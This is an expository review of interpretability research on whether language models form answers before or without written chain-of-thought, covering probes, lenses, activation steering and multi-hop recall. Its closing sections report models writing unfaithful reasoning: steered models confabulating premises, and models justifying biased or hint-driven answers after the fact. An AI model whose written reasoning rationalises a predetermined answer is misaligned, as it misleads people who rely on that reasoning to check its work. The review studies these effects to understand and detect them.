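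Writing a running parity makes the task easier to learn, since each new value depends only on the previous value and the next digit. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of up to 500 bits and varied how often they wrote the running value. The models succeeded when they wrote it at least every third digit or so. Writing dots instead helped much less, even when the dots far outnumbered the digits. Amiri and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified transformer where each attention head attends to only one token at a time, the written reasoning for parity must grow in proportion to the string's length.

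*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) introduced the cycle task as a problem without shortcuts. On random graphs, a transformer soon reached more than 80% accuracy, apparently by using clues such as how many arrows touch each point. In the cycle task, the arrows form either one loop of 2n points or two separate loops of n points each. Every point looks alike, and any n − 1 arrows look the same in both cases, so a model has to combine at least n arrows to get any clue to the answer. A small transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7.

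### Twelve tasks and two models

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without written reasoning, on parity, cycles, subsequence sums and nine more familiar tasks. They also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same tasks, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the right format. The trained model writes about 1,300 characters of reasoning per question, compared with about 10,600 for Qwen3-32B. Xu and colleagues treat the smaller model as an upper bound on how far ahead a model can plan, because its reasoning is more direct.

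The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the tasks grouped into Xu and colleagues' three classes. The first three tasks require explicit steps, the next five involve mathematics or logic, and the last four depend mainly on knowledge or reading.

| Task | Question | Chance | Qwen3-32B, direct | Qwen3-32B, reasoned | Trained 7B, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Is a digit's count odd or even? | 50 | 46.8 | 80.9 | 98.3 |
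| Cycle | Does a path join two points? | 50 | 45.4 | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| Subsum | What is the last digit of the largest sum? | 10 | 8.4 | 94.7 | 87.6 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 20 | 49.0 | 97.9 | 94.4 |
| MATH | High-school competition problems | 20 | 39.3 | 97.7 | 87.3 |
| AIME | Harder competition problems | 20 | 33.3 | 76.7 | 56.7 |
| MuSR | Deductions from long stories | 20 | 55.8 | 65.5 | 53.8 |
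| Zebra | Logic puzzles about who lives where | 16.7 | 50.6 | 90.2 | 94.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 20 | 77.6 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| MMLU | Knowledge from 57 subjects | 25 | 78.8 | 91.4 | 78.5 |
| QuALITY | Questions about passages from stories | 25 | 92.6 | 97.3 | 89.9 |
| GPQA | Expert-level science | 20 | 42.6 | 63.8 | 36.4 |

Qwen3-32B does no better than guessing on the first three tasks when it answers directly. It and the smaller Qwen3-8B both score 45.4% on cycles, which may mean that both models gave the same answer to nearly every question. Formatting failures probably explain Qwen3-8B's direct scores of 0.6% on Subsum and 3.3% on AIME, which are far below chance.

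### When the answer appears

Xu and colleagues call their probe Tele-Lens. It takes the activations h at one token and one layer, passes them through a small trained network, and then uses the model's own output matrix L to turn the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

p = softmax( GeLU(h · A) · B · L ).

Only A and B are trained. A reduces the activations (5,120 numbers in Qwen3-32B) to 256 numbers, and B expands them again. GeLU is a standard non-linear function. The probe is trained to predict the answer the model eventually gave, which is always one of 20 tokens. The researchers trained one probe for each layer, on tokens from throughout the reasoning.

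A short parity problem shows what the probe has to find. Suppose the model has to count the 7s in 7177. It goes through the digits and writes the running count:

| Digit | Running count | Parity so far |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | odd |
| 1 | 1 | odd |
| 7 | 2 | even |
| 7 | 3 | odd |

After the third digit, the text gives a count of 2. The last digit has been in the prompt from the start, so the model could look ahead, add one and have the answer "odd" before it writes the last line. Xu and colleagues measured the average probability that the probe gave to the model's final answer at these points in real problems:

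| Point in the reasoning | Trained 7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Highest value after that | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The probe finds no sign that either model looks even one digit ahead, but the models may still have an accurate running count in their activations. A probe for the final answer would miss this count, because each remaining digit can change the parity. In the two parity problems that Xu and colleagues print with their digits, the target makes up 18 of 41 digits and 9 of 14. If this is typical, the last digit changes the parity about half the time, so even a perfect count of the earlier digits would predict the final answer only about half the time.

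On the cycle task, the probe's accuracy also stays near 50% until the last step. The trained model follows the arrows one by one from the first point, and the probe can read the answer only once the model has reached the second point or returned to the first. When there is a single loop, Xu and colleagues choose the two points at random, so some pairs are only a few arrows apart, whereas Abbe and colleagues always place them on opposite sides of the loop.

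On the knowledge tasks CommonsenseQA and MMLU, by contrast, the probe's accuracy rises within the first few tokens of the reasoning. But on almost all twelve tasks, the best early probe is less accurate than the model's direct answer, which is less accurate than its reasoned answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression based on familiar patterns, and that the model has not already worked through the problem internally.

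The gap between the probe and the direct answer only weakly supports that conclusion. A model answering directly can use all its remaining layers, whereas the probe is a small network that reads the activations at only one layer. Each probe is also used for all twelve tasks. A better probe might find a more accurate answer at the same point. These limitations matter less for parity and cycles, where the direct answers are also at chance.

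Xu and colleagues also trained versions of the probe to predict the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. For each of the next two tokens, the correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time. Accuracy fell for later tokens, except on tasks such as parity and cycles, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. The probe predicted the length of the reasoning well on parity and subsequence sums, but on those tasks the length of the input determines it. On cycles, the length depends on how far apart the two points are, and the probe could not predict it reliably.

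### Skipping the reasoning

If the answer is already clear at the start, the model may not need to reason at all. To test this, Xu and colleagues let the model write five tokens of reasoning and measured how certain the probe was about the answer. They used normalised entropy, where pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the i-th of the 20 possible answers:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₂₀ log p₂₀) / log 20.

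H is 0 when the probe puts all its weight on one answer and 1 when it gives every answer the same weight. If H fell below 0.1 at any of the five tokens, the researchers stopped the reasoning and made the model answer directly.

Under this rule, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU, 3.2% of QuALITY, 1.2% of GPQA and 0.2% of MuSR. It never skipped on the other seven tasks. The average skip rate over all twelve tasks was 2.8%, and average accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points.

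A small loss is expected when the model skips reasoning so rarely. But skipping it on the same number of questions at random would have lost about 0.23 points on average, based on the gaps between direct and reasoned accuracy in the table above, so the early signal seems to pick out questions the model can answer without reasoning. With a looser threshold of 0.2, Qwen3-32B skipped reasoning on 6.2% of questions on average and lost 0.37 points.

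The trained 7B model skipped more often. At the 0.1 threshold, it skipped 55.6% of QuALITY questions and 40.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, and its average accuracy fell by 0.47 points. Neither model skipped any parity or cycle problems at any threshold tested, as expected when the probe can only guess at the start.

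## Looked-up facts, chains of facts and ordering puzzles

Xu and colleagues' probe detected early hints of the answer on knowledge questions, but none on parity or cycles. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found a similar contrast in a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B-it. They asked it to think step by step about 400 questions and searched its activations for the answer before it wrote any reasoning. They usually found the right answer when the question required recalling one fact, but almost never when it required putting objects in order.

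### Turning activations into words

Zahedi and colleagues used lenses, which turn the activations at one token and one layer into a ranking of every token in the model's vocabulary. The logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used on filler tokens, shows what the model would write next if it skipped its remaining layers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, shows which words the activations tend to make the model write, either next or later on. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Both lenses fit one formula:

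lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J · h ) ).

Here h is the activations, norm rescales them, and W is the matrix the model itself uses to score each token. The logit lens leaves h unchanged, so its J is the identity matrix. For the J-lens, J is an average of derivatives:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t.

Each derivative measures how a small change at token t alters the final-layer activations at the same or a later token, t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 prompts, so J captures an activation's usual effect rather than its effect in any one text.

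The lenses differ most in the lower layers. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's name, the J-lens ranked the state among its top five words from about layer 7 of 34, while the logit lens did so only from about layer 22. "Texas" is unlikely to be the next word after "Dallas", but the answer that comes later depends on it.

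Neither the logit lens nor the J-lens is trained on labelled answers, so they can't learn from examples that 2 + 3 is 5, as Kudo and colleagues' early probes apparently did. But both can only read answers that fit in a single token, and the J-lens may work better on some models than others. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, although J was fitted on at most 150 texts.

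### Answers before the reasoning

Zahedi and colleagues counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer of any token before the reasoning. This gives a lens many chances to succeed, so they ran the same search for a plausible wrong answer, such as Lisbon when the correct answer was Madrid. The last three columns show how often a lens ranked the word first, as a share of the questions the model answered correctly.

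| Type | What the question needs | Answered correctly, of 100 | Logit lens | J-lens | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | One science fact or a capital | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop | A fact about the country where a celebrity was born | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial | Deduction from rules, or keeping track of changes in a story | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
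| Ordering | Arranging objects from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

On ordering puzzles, the wrong answer scores higher than the right one because each puzzle names several wrong objects and the researchers counted whichever of those ranked highest. If a lens ranked five objects at random, a wrong one would come first four times as often as the right one, which is close to the ratio in the table.

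The percentages cover only the 258 questions that Gemma answered correctly after reasoning. This matters most for multi-hop questions, where Gemma answered only 44 of 100 correctly and the 43% is 19 of those 44. Gemma was probably least sure of the facts on the 56 questions it got wrong, so the figure for all 100 may well be lower.

The filter could also make an early answer look more common than it is. Suppose the model leans towards "True" on every deduction question and usually gives it as the final answer. The filter would then keep mostly questions whose right answer is "True". A lens that always shows "True" would look accurate on these, and the wrong answer, "False", would hardly ever appear. Breaking down the kept questions by answer would show whether this happened.

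### Why ordering puzzles differ

Many deduction and story-tracking questions may need few successive steps, even though they look as serial as ordering puzzles. If a story says that Mary went to the kitchen, then the garden, then the office, a model can find her by looking up the last move. If Anne is big, big people are kind and kind people are quiet, the model has to apply two rules, but it only has to carry forward one conclusion at a time.

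In an ordering puzzle, a single clue is often not enough to determine which object goes where. Suppose there are three books in a row, the red one is somewhere to the left of the green one, and the blue one is not at either end. The first clue allows either red or blue to be leftmost, and the second allows either red or green, so together they show that red is leftmost. With more objects, a model has to keep track of several partial arrangements or rule them out one by one, which is easier if it can write them down.

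The contrast is not explained by how hard the tasks are for Gemma, at least when difficulty is measured by accuracy after reasoning. Gemma did better on ordering puzzles than on multi-hop questions (61 correct against 44), yet its answers to the multi-hop questions were far more often readable in advance. Gemma may also work out part of the order early and store it as positions, which a lens set to detect the object's name would not pick up. Zahedi and colleagues do not report how often Gemma solves the puzzles when it answers directly, a figure that would help to rule this out.

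Larger models answering without written reasoning are also better at following a chain than at combining clues. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in this setting. On chains of up to ten lookups, accuracy rose from 63% with GPT-5.5 to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. On Puzzle Baron logic puzzles, in which the solver matches items from a list of clues, it rose from 3% to 35%. It rose from 25% to 31% on sudoku and from 3% to 15% on KenKen, a number-grid puzzle with sums.

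### Where the model uses the middle fact

Zahedi and colleagues did not edit any activations in the step-by-step study, so they do not show that Gemma uses the answers it forms in advance. They edited activations on the prompts about capitals instead, which Gemma completes directly. Gemma answered 25 of 46 questions about the United States correctly and 30 of 51 about other countries. In most of its errors, it gave the intermediate answer, such as "Florida" instead of Florida's capital.

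In the Dallas question, "Texas" is readable at two tokens: at "Dallas", and from layer 23 at the last token, "is", where the model has to produce the answer. To find out which one matters, the researchers replaced the old word's direction, d_old, with that of a new word, d_new:

h′ = h − (h · d_old) d_old + s |h · d_old| d_new.

The dot product measures how much of the old word the activations contain. The edit removes that amount and adds four times as much of the new word (s = 4). Swapping Texas for California at "Dallas" changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Over 40 pairs of American questions, such swaps produced the new state's capital 92% of the time. Swapping the country in the other questions worked 98% of the time, and random edits of the same size never worked.

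At the last token, the same swap worked in at most 8% of American pairs and 22% of the others. On the Dallas question, it made the model answer "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the capital from the state stored at the city's name, not from the copy at the last token.

But copying all the activations at the last token from a question about another city did change the answer from layer 25 onwards, so some of those activations affect the answer. The J-lens direction for "California" may only push the model to write that word when it is about to answer, and the model may store which state it is in some other form for further use.

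The edits also make the lens results for the other countries harder to interpret. In 77% of those questions, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country, as if the model had memorised which capital goes with which city. But if it had, swapping the country should have made little difference, unless the edit was strong enough to override the memory.

Gurnee and colleagues ran similar swaps on 50 two-hop questions in Anthropic's Claude models. In a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer itself, so they were probably not just inserting the new answer.

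The team then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Doing this over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on the two-hop questions to nearly zero. Accuracy on school word problems fell much less when Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, which suggests that writing a result down can replace holding it in the activations.

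### Chains of facts without written reasoning

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly without finding the middle fact. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it can answer without working out the year.

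Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tried to prevent such shortcuts by joining facts that rarely occur together, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones correctly. The table shows the scores of two newer models, first without filler and then with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question as filler.

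| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% → 31% | 5% → 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 60% | 18% → 34% |

All the models Greenblatt tested were at or near chance on four hops. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the opening of its answer and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that unreported reasoning inflated its scores.

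Greenblatt also asked models for the sum of two facts, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. A model can look up both facts in parallel, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right. When Greenblatt instead asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, Opus 4.5's accuracy fell to 7.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The harder questions also left out atomic numbers as starting facts, but the main difference is one extra lookup that can't start until the model has the sum.

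Models handle much longer chains if the facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning off on chains of facts from Wikidata, and reports detailed results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models. When these three models had to recall the facts from memory, they completed 37–64% of two-hop chains and at most 12% of those with four or more hops, even though the test kept only chains for which the model could answer a separate question about each fact. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed in with 16 decoy chains, they completed every two-hop chain and at least 94% of three-hop chains. At six hops, Kimi completed 29%, while the other two were at chance.

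This advantage disappeared when the links branched. Detkov and colleagues gave the same models a random network of 50 to 60 points, each joined to about three others. The models could name a neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but could name a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time. Finding a point two links away takes the same number of hops as an easy Wikidata chain, but the model also has to choose among several routes and check that no shorter one exists.

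Models have to learn to combine facts from a prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), newly trained models with 8 billion parameters read the birth years of three people, then three sentences, each saying that a new person was born in the same year as one of them. When asked for a new person's birth year, the standard transformers were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

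### Why remembered chains break

A model can attend to a fact in the prompt from any layer, but it may be able to recall a stored fact only in certain layers. If it finds the middle fact of a chain in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers where it could recall the next one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that models often retrieve the middle fact correctly but don't use it in higher layers.

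Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this explanation in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They trained models on new facts and forced them to store the facts in the right order across their layers. The models still could not combine two facts without written reasoning. They could do so if both facts had appeared in the same training document or the same prompt, or if they had learned one of them during their original training. The order of storage therefore can't be the whole explanation.

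GPT-6 Astra can complete longer chains than earlier models. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handmade prompts, and the company's interface reported no reasoning tokens for either model. One question starts from Einstein's birthplace. The model has to find the longest river through that city, the national capital farthest downstream on it and the inventor whose name that capital's airport bears, then count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani shortened the chain by supplying the early results:

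| Question starts from | Steps left | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |

The percentages come from 20 to 50 attempts at a single chain, so their exact values mean little, but Astra's accuracy rises each time the model has less left to look up.

Astra's design may account for part of its lead. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that the model runs some of its layers repeatedly, and OpenAI's reply that it had limited this repetition. Subramani suggests that a loop gives the model another chance to recall facts from layers it has already passed, which would help with chains of remembered facts even if the total depth grew little. But Sol and Astra may differ in many other ways, so a fair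 test would compare two models that differ only in the loop.

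## Yes-or-no judgements

Zahedi and colleagues did not edit Gemma's activations while it reasoned, so they could not tell whether the answers they read in advance had any effect. Cox and colleagues, whose study has also appeared as *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, predicted a model's answers to yes-or-no questions before it started to reason, then pushed its activations towards the opposite answer while it wrote.

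The five models are small and had no special training in long reasoning: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Each model answered questions from four tasks:

- **Anachronisms:** does a sentence about someone using an iPhone at Iwo Jima contain an anachronism?
- **Social judgements:** is it appropriate to tell on people?
- **Sports:** is it plausible that the footballer Kylian Mbappé "went in studs up"?
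- **Logical deduction:** given clues about the order of three books, is the black one leftmost?

Every prompt contains four solved examples with written reasoning. It offers "yes" and "no" as options A and B in random order, so a probe cannot succeed by predicting a letter.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

The pre-reasoning probe uses the direction w, the average activations for "yes" minus those for "no". A new question's score is the cosine of the angle between w and the question's activations x at the colon just before the reasoning:

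s = (x · w) / (|x| |w|).

Cox and colleagues built one such probe per layer and reported the layer with the highest AUC on the 500 test questions. Using the same questions to choose the layer inflates the lower scores a little. In the table, the figure in brackets is the model's gain in accuracy, in percentage points, when it reasoned instead of answering directly.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social judgements | Sports | Logical deduction |
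|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (+4.1) | 0.996 (+2.6) | 0.924 (+9.2) | 0.688 (−0.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (+0.4) | 0.996 (−1.2) | 0.956 (+11.2) | 0.878 (+24.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (−10.4) | 0.993 (−0.4) | 0.808 (+7.8) | 0.707 (+3.4) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (0.0) | 0.998 (−1.4) | 0.903 (+11.2) | 0.690 (+10.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (+11.8) | 0.998 (−0.6) | 0.961 (+7.4) | 0.778 (+10.2) |
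| Average | 0.996 (+1.2) | 0.996 (−0.2) | 0.910 (+9.4) | 0.748 (+9.7) |

On anachronisms and social judgements, the probe predicts the final answer almost perfectly before the model writes any reasoning. Han and colleagues' concern that a probe may be reading the next word applies less here, because the next words begin the reasoning and the answer comes much later.

### Probe scores and the gain from reasoning

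Cox and colleagues conclude that probe scores tend to be lower on tasks where reasoning is more useful. The two tasks with near-perfect probe scores fit this pattern, since they gain almost nothing from reasoning on average. But the size of the gain can't explain why the average AUC is 0.91 for sports and 0.75 for logical deduction, because the two tasks gain almost the same amount, 9.4 and 9.7 points.

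Within logical deduction, the pattern is reversed. Gemma 2 9B gains the most from reasoning (24.2 points) and has the highest AUC of the five models. Gemma 2 2B has the lowest AUC and gains nothing, getting 62.4% of the questions right directly and 62.2% with reasoning, when guessing would give about 50%. It probably often fails to work out the answer at all, so its low AUC is poor evidence that it does so while writing. Cox and colleagues also sampled the models' text with some randomness, so a model that doesn't strongly favour either answer could answer the same question differently on another run, and no probe could predict which answer it would give.

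The structure of the questions may better explain the gap between sports and logic. To judge a sentence about Mbappé, a model has to recall his sport and the sport the phrase belongs to, then compare them. It can do both lookups in parallel, as with the sums of two facts that Claude Opus 4.5 mostly got right without reasoning. Writing the facts down may still make recall more reliable, which would explain the gain. For a deduction question, the model has to combine clues into an order and then check a statement against it. At the colon, the model may already have part of the order but not the verdict, and a probe for "yes" would not detect that partial order.

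The gain is also an imperfect measure of what the reasoning contributes, because the two conditions have different prompts. For direct answers, Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning from the solved examples as well as from the model's response. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on anachronisms rises from 75.2% to 87.0% with reasoning, so at least 11.8% of its answers differ between the two conditions. Yet the probe predicts its reasoned answers almost perfectly from activations that precede the reasoning. At least some of the improvement may therefore come from the examples, which have already affected those activations.

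### Removing or replacing the reasoning

In a second pair of tests, Cox and colleagues left the examples unchanged. They took 50 questions that a model had answered correctly with reasoning and replaced its reasoning with dots, followed by the opening words of the answer. Separately, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. GPT-5 had to leave out any sentence that commented on the answer. The table shows how often the answer changed, averaged over the five models, with the range in brackets.

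| Task | Dots | Misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 7% (2–14) | 68% (52–78) |
| Social judgements | 1% (0–2) | 18% (10–38) |
| Sports | 24% (10–52) | 36% (16–54) |
| Logical deduction | 6% (0–20) | 32% (18–40) |

Cox and colleagues interpret the many unchanged answers as a sign that the models often decide before they reason. The results with dots support this for social judgements and anachronisms. These two tasks have the same probe scores, but misleading reasoning affects them differently. Models usually change a readable answer about an anachronism when the text points the other way, but usually keep a readable social judgement. One possible reason is that a false date can settle whether a sentence is anachronistic, while a false detail may matter less to whether an action is appropriate.

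On logical deduction, the dots test and the probe seem to give conflicting results. Replacing Qwen 2.5 3B's written reasoning with dots changed none of the 50 answers, so the model did not need that reasoning on those questions, yet the probe's AUC is only 0.690. This may be partly because the dots test covers only correct answers, whereas the probe must also predict wrong ones, which are probably less stable. The model also runs several more forward passes between the colon and its answer, and could solve a short puzzle in them.

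The same result shows how much the choice of prompt matters. Reasoning raises this model's accuracy on logical deduction from 72.4% to 83.2%. If dots were equivalent to direct answering, they should have made at least 13% of the answers it gets right with reasoning wrong, or six or seven out of 50. Cox and colleagues suggest that the dots condition is easier because the model can still learn from the reasoning in the examples.

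Dots can also make a task harder. They changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers on sports, so the model did no better than guessing on questions it had previously got right. When it answered directly, with examples in the same format, it got 77.8% of all sports questions right. The dots probably interfered with its answers, so the 52% probably overstates how much it needs reasoning.

### Steering towards the opposite answer

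To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered each model away from its correct answers. They steered at the layer with the best probe, on every token after the colon, and increased the strength α from 0 to 20 in steps of 2. For comparison, they also steered along random directions, choosing a new one for each question.

For every model and task, steering along w flipped more than half of the answers, and more than steering along random directions did. Guessing would flip half of them, so the clearest evidence comes from the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Random directions had less effect in these models than in the smaller ones, while w worked about as well.

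The usable range of strengths is narrow. As α grows, the models more often produce text without a recognisable answer, so Cox and colleagues ended most of the runs before α reached 20. The flip rates include only responses with an answer, so they leave out the cases where steering did the most damage.

Another limitation is that the probe reads the activations at the colon, but steering starts at the next token and continues until the model has written its answer. The experiment therefore shows that w can influence the answer while the model is writing, but not that the answer stored at the colon normally determines the outcome. A more direct test would change the activations only at the colon and let the model write the rest without steering.

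### What steered models write

When steering produced a wrong answer, Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

In confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the answer. One question states that Mya finished a golf tournament below Ada and that Mel finished above Ada, and asks whether Ada could have finished first. When steered towards "yes", Qwen 2.5 1.5B reversed the second clue, writing that Ada finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada could have finished first. On a social question, the same model described telling on people as whistleblowing and therefore commendable.

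In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow from them. For example, Gemma 2 2B was told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and had to judge the statement that limes are the cheapest. When steered towards "no", it repeated that limes are the cheapest but then called the statement implausible.

Many steered responses have both faults, a false premise and a conclusion that does not follow, and Cox and colleagues label these hallucinations. To check GPT-5-mini's consistency, they had it classify a random sample of 200 responses twice. The first round gives an idea of the overall mix:

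| Premises | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All true | 5 (sound) | 40 (non-entailment) |
| At least one false | 47 (confabulation) | 108 (hallucination) |

More than half of the sampled responses are hallucinations, which are more common at higher steering strengths and on logical deduction. GPT-5-mini must have mislabelled the five "sound" responses, since every answer in the sample was wrong. It gave 81.5% of the responses the same label in both rounds.

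### Other explanations for the flips

Steering might flip answers just by damaging the model's ability to reason. Cox and colleagues reply that random directions would then work equally well, and that a damaged model could not produce a coherent false argument for the answer it is being pushed towards. The first reply is stronger, because coherent false arguments make up less than a quarter of the sample. The large share of hallucinations suggests that damage contributes to many of the flips.

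Steering with w may instead change what the model writes, and the text then determines the answer, without the model having a separate commitment to one. Cox and colleagues point to non-entailment, where the text still supports the original answer but the model gives the opposite one. In these cases, something other than the written argument must have changed the answer. But steering is still active when the model writes "yes" or "no", so it may have pushed the model towards that word only at that point. The limes example would look the same if the model had never formed an answer in advance. If steering works through the text, we would expect confabulation, which was slightly more common in the sample.

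Cox and colleagues also think w captures a general concept, such as implausibility, that is enough to give the answer in the context of a question. They doubt that a model has a specific feature for "my answer is no". They applied the logit lens to the probe directions. In Gemma 2 9B, the top words for the direction for sentences with an anachronism included "impossible". In Qwen 2.5 7B, the top words for the "no" direction on social judgements included "inappropriate" and "violates". Many of the other top words were fragments with no clear connection to the task.

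This makes the near-perfect probe scores easier to understand. A model may represent an iPhone at Iwo Jima as impossible while processing the sentence, without a separate step for deciding how to answer. This also makes it harder to rule out that steering affects the verdict through the written reasoning. If steering adds a signal of impossibility at every token, it could change which facts the model writes as well as the verdict it draws from them.

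### Steering models trained to reason

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, an open model that OpenAI trained to reason at length. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower on the other three tasks. Steering flipped hardly any more answers than random directions did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models depend more on their written reasoning because their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers.

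The design of GPT-OSS 20B may also be responsible. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left this model out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique. They steered two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on whether to use a software tool. The same kind of averaged direction flipped up to 79% of decisions, while a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

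Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned. On one set of questions, the strongest push towards using a tool flipped 62% of its decisions with reasoning and 29% without. Training a model to reason therefore does not always protect its answer from steering. However, choosing a tool is a different task from spotting an anachronism, and a model that reasons writes more tokens at which the push can act.

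Cox and colleagues expect reasoning models to keep some precomputed answers because it saves effort. A model that is already confident gains little by deriving its answer again. If it makes a mistake while doing so, it may do better to return to its original answer than to follow the mistake. Keeping the original answer is a problem when that answer is wrong.

### Biased answers without steering

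Even when no one has edited their activations, models can favour an answer before they reason. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested frontier models on pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that compares the two sizes should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Some models instead tended to give the same answer to both and wrote a justification each time.

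The study counts a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differs by at least 50%. The model must also lean towards "yes" or "no" across the group of similar questions, and do worse on the version where that lean gives the wrong answer. These conditions help exclude cases where the model merely recalled different facts on different attempts. Probes showed that the lean was partly present in the activations before the reasoning began.

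In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) deliberately biased models by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an earlier reply attributed to the model, or a tag that marked one option as correct. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on general knowledge, school science, common sense and algebra, and compared each model's answers with and without the hint.

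Suppose a model answers A without a hint. If a hint for B makes it switch to B, Mirtaheri and Belkin call the response motivated. If it stays with A despite that hint, the response is resistant. If the hint is for A and the model answers A, the response is aligned. Motivated and aligned responses both agree with the hint, so a reader can't tell them apart from the final answer alone.

The models followed hints least often on algebra problems and more often on common-sense questions. This fits the earlier contrast between calculation and recall, but the models' confidence in their answers could also differ between the two types of question.

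### Probing for the effect of a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe does not predict the answer itself. It predicts whether the model's response will be motivated, and it can combine features in ways that a single direction like w cannot. It compares a new set of activations x with each training example x′ by a similarity score:

K(x, x′) = exp( −√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)) / L ).

L controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M controls how much each direction in activation space counts. The method fits a predictor with these similarities, gives more weight to the directions in which the prediction changes most, and fits again. Mirtaheri and Belkin repeated this ten times. The resulting probes generally beat linear ones, especially before the reasoning.

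Before the model wrote anything, the probes distinguished motivated responses from the other two kinds with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, the questions and the hint. These scores are well above chance but well below those Cox and colleagues got for anachronisms. The probes may partly be detecting the model's confidence, since a hint presumably sways the answer more easily when confidence is low. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not edit the activations, so they leave open whether the features their probes use affect the answer.

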